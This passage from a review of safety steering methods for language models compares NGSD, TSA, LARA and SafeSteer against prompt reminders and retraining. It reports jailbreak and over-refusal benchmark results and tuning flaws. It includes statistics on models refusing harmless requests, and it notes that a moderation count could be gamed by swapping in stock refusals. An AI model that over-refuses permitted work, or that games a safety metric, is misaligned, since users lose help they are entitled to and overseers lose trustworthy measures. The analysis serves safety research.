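One drawback of counting refusals is that the best reply to a harmful request might explain the danger and suggest a safe alternative, which RISA's definition would count as under-refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a steering method that aims for such replies, because steering towards refusal often produces rigid refusals.

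Usefulness tests measure whether the safeguard makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, AlpacaEval has 805 everyday instructions, and Just-Eval rates replies for qualities such as clarity and factual accuracy.

### Steering against a plain safety instruction

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt that reminds the model to be safe. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so a steering method that can't beat it has little practical value. Shen and colleagues include such a reminder among their baselines.

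Their own method, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), is close to DExperts in spirit. They train the smallest model in a family to refuse harmful requests and use it as the expert for a larger one. When the method intervenes, the next-token probabilities become

p = p_base + α(p_expert − p_base).

Two mechanisms limit the intervention. Before replying, the model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity (S), for how directly someone could act on the answer, for attempts to get around safety rules, and for how specifically it names a target. If P₁ and P₂ are the two highest of the last three ratings, the risk is

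r = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4).

If the score is above 5, α is 0.9. Otherwise it is 0.1. A request with a severity of 4 and other ratings of 8, 6 and 2 scores 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, so α is 0.9 and the expert has strong influence. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 80% to the first word of a compliant reply and 20% to the first word of a refusal, while the expert assigns them 10% and 90%. The blended probabilities are then 17% and 83%. With α = 0.1, they would be 73% and 27%. NGSD always picks the most likely token, so at this step it would begin a refusal with α = 0.9, but with α = 0.1 it would pick the same word as the base model.

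The "single neuron" in the title is an added counter, not a neuron inside the model, and it controls when the expert intervenes. At each token, the counter adds half the total absolute difference between the two models' probabilities, while its earlier total slowly decays. Once the total passes a threshold, the expert intervenes and the counter resets, so only persistent or very large disagreements trigger the expert.

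The table shows results for Vicuna, an early chat model with weak safety training, and two newer models. The first column averages three sets of adversarial prompts, and the second averages three tests in which the reply had already begun to comply:

| Model and safeguard | Harmful replies, adversarial prompts | Harmful replies, reply already begun | XSTest errors | FalseReject requests answered | GSM8K accuracy |
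|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 67% | 14.0% | 79.2% | 21.5% |
| with reminder | 49% | 12% | 18.7% | 63.9% | 11.4% |
| with NGSD | 4% | 6% | 18.2% | 65.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 49% | 15.6% | 22.0% | 81.5% |
| with reminder | 7% | 4% | 32.4% | 16.8% | 69.1% |
| with NGSD | 1% | 4% | 21.8% | 16.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 3% | 13.6% | 60.0% | 93.2% |
| with reminder | 6% | 1% | 11.9% | 45.8% | 92.8% |
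| with NGSD | 3% | 1% | 15.8% | 45.1% | 93.3% |

On Vicuna, NGSD was far safer than the reminder and reduced maths performance less. On Llama 3.1, its main advantage was usefulness, because the reminder doubled the XSTest errors and lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points. Qwen3 had little room to improve. The adversarial scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests 50 prompts per set. If so, the difference on Qwen3 is about nine harmful replies against four out of 150. The reminder also made fewer XSTest errors there. For a well-trained chat model, a one-sentence reminder in the prompt may work nearly as well as adding a second model.

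In all three cases, NGSD answered fewer FalseReject requests and made more XSTest errors than the unprotected model. This contradicts Shen and colleagues' claim that it reduces unsafe output "without increasing false rejection". Llama 3.1 already refused nearly four in five FalseReject requests without any added safeguard, so pushing it further towards refusal is a questionable aim.

The comparison also has a tuning problem. The researchers chose the two values of α after measuring the trade-off on attack success, GSM8K and FalseReject, which are also among the reported tests. They don't describe similar tuning for the other safeguards or any attempt to improve the reminder's wording. In their Just-Eval results for Llama 3.1, the reminder and another baseline score identically on all five qualities, so one row is probably a copying error. They didn't test a retrained version of the target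 models.

### Test-Time Safety Alignment

Saglam and Kalogerias applied TIDE, their method of adjusting the prompt's embeddings, to five chat models with the chat template in place. Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA) replaces Perspective with OpenAI's moderation service and minimises the highest of the 13 category scores. It stops when that score falls below 0.1 or after ten rounds. Each model wrote three replies of 128 tokens per prompt at a temperature of 0.1.

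They compared TSA with three other safeguards on Llama 3.1-8B. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, RESTA does something similar with noise in the embeddings, and AdaSteer adds steering vectors to the activations. The table counts the prompts whose replies the moderation service flagged:

| Safeguard on Llama 3.1-8B | 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts | 400 direct harmful prompts |
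|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 17 |
| RESTA | 199 | 25 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 22 |
| TSA | 0 | 0 |

The zeros have the same weakness as TIDE's toxic rates, because the same service is used to guide the search and count the failures. This time the researchers report no check with a second scorer. An operator with access to the service could also get a count of zero without any search by replacing every flagged reply with a stock refusal. On Llama, TSA took about 12 seconds per prompt.

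TSA's added delay would be justified if its replacement replies were more helpful than a stock refusal, but the experiments don't measure this. Saglam and Kalogerias tested 210 harmless prompts with adversarial wording and found that moderation scores didn't rise. This result can't confirm their conclusion that TSA doesn't push models towards refusing, because an ordinary refusal gets a low moderation score too. XSTest or FalseReject would have been the right test for that.

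The settings also favour TSA. For each of the five models, the researchers searched 24 to 35 combinations of noise and step size for TSA on 75 prompts. They ran AdaSteer with the settings its developers published for Llama 3.1. For RESTA, they raised the published noise level, which was meant for Llama 2, because a higher one worked better. They did not test a safety instruction in the prompt or a fine-tuned model, and they regard training as complementary to their approach.

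### Retraining on harmfulness labels

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares steering with retraining. The models tested, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, had been trained to follow instructions but had no separate safety training, so the experiment shows what each approach can add to models without such training.

They train a helpfulness scorer r and a harm scorer c on BeaverTails and rank replies by

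r − λc,

where λ is the price of harm. Suppose one draft has r = 5 and c = 4, and another has r = 3 and c = −2. At λ = 0 the first draft wins. The second wins once λ exceeds 1/3, and at λ = 0.6 the scores are 2.6 and 4.2.

Most methods set λ by trial and error. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) calculates it from a limit on average harm. A higher λ can only lower the expected harm, so a simple search finds the smallest value that meets the limit. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each, then chose a slightly cautious value to allow for sampling error.

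The calculation is exact for an idealised choice among complete replies, which best-of-20 approximates. It is only a rule of thumb when applied to single tokens, because nobody can score an unfinished reply exactly.

Unlike retraining, selection is limited to replies the model already writes. For Llama, the average harm score of the selected replies was −3.50 with no penalty on harm (lower is safer). Capping the average at −4 required a penalty weight of λ = 0.6, capping it at −4.5 required λ = 17.4, and no value of λ was enough to lower it to −5.

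The retrained baselines were Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with the same two kinds of score, and SafeDPO, a variant of DPO. On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, Safe-RLHF gave the Llama model the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with LARA came second among the methods that balanced the two well, and it was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Three methods that reweight single tokens, including CD-Q, made the model less helpful than it was without steering. Mudgal and colleagues also found that token-level steering barely worked for helpful and harmless replies.

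These rankings come from two scoring models released by the Safe-RLHF group, and the models may favour methods built on similar data. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Safe-RLHF still came first, and best-of-20 was about level with SafeDPO. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely differed between λ = 0 and much higher values. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That's plausible, but the evidence that choosing λ carefully helps then depends on the scoring models, which are closer to LARA's own training data.

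Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO ran with their published settings, while LARA's λ was fitted to each model. The token-level methods all ran at one fixed strength, so better tuning might have helped them. The experiment didn't include a safety instruction in the prompt. Including one would have been useful, because it might help most, or fail most clearly, with models that follow instructions but lack safety training.

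### Combining safety training with steering

An operator can combine the two approaches. SASA worked better on the instruction-trained Llama than on the completion model, and Mudgal and colleagues needed fewer drafts when they steered a model already trained with DPO. TSA also depends on earlier training. It cleared every flagged reply on four of the five models, but on Gemma 3-1B it left 59 of the 278 flagged adversarial prompts still flagged. Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that Gemma's safety training is too thin or its embeddings too small, and conclude that their method amplifies safety training but can't fully replace it.

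Steering a model that already refuses a lot can easily make it refuse too much. Like DeStein, the activation steering in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector is a "refusal direction", so adding it makes refusals more likely and subtracting it makes compliance more likely. This method adds the vector whether or not the request is harmful, so newer methods try to add it selectively. According to *ALTSTEER*, their ways of deciding when to add it can be unreliable when the subject changes. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) says that earlier attempts to steer refusals made models markedly less coherent.

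*SafeSteer* (2026) avoids this problem by steering only during training. It steers one copy of a model towards refusal and trains another copy to learn safety from it. The steered copy refused nearly all of the 805 harmless AlpacaEval instructions, so it would be useless as an assistant, but the trained copy showed no over-refusal on the same instructions.
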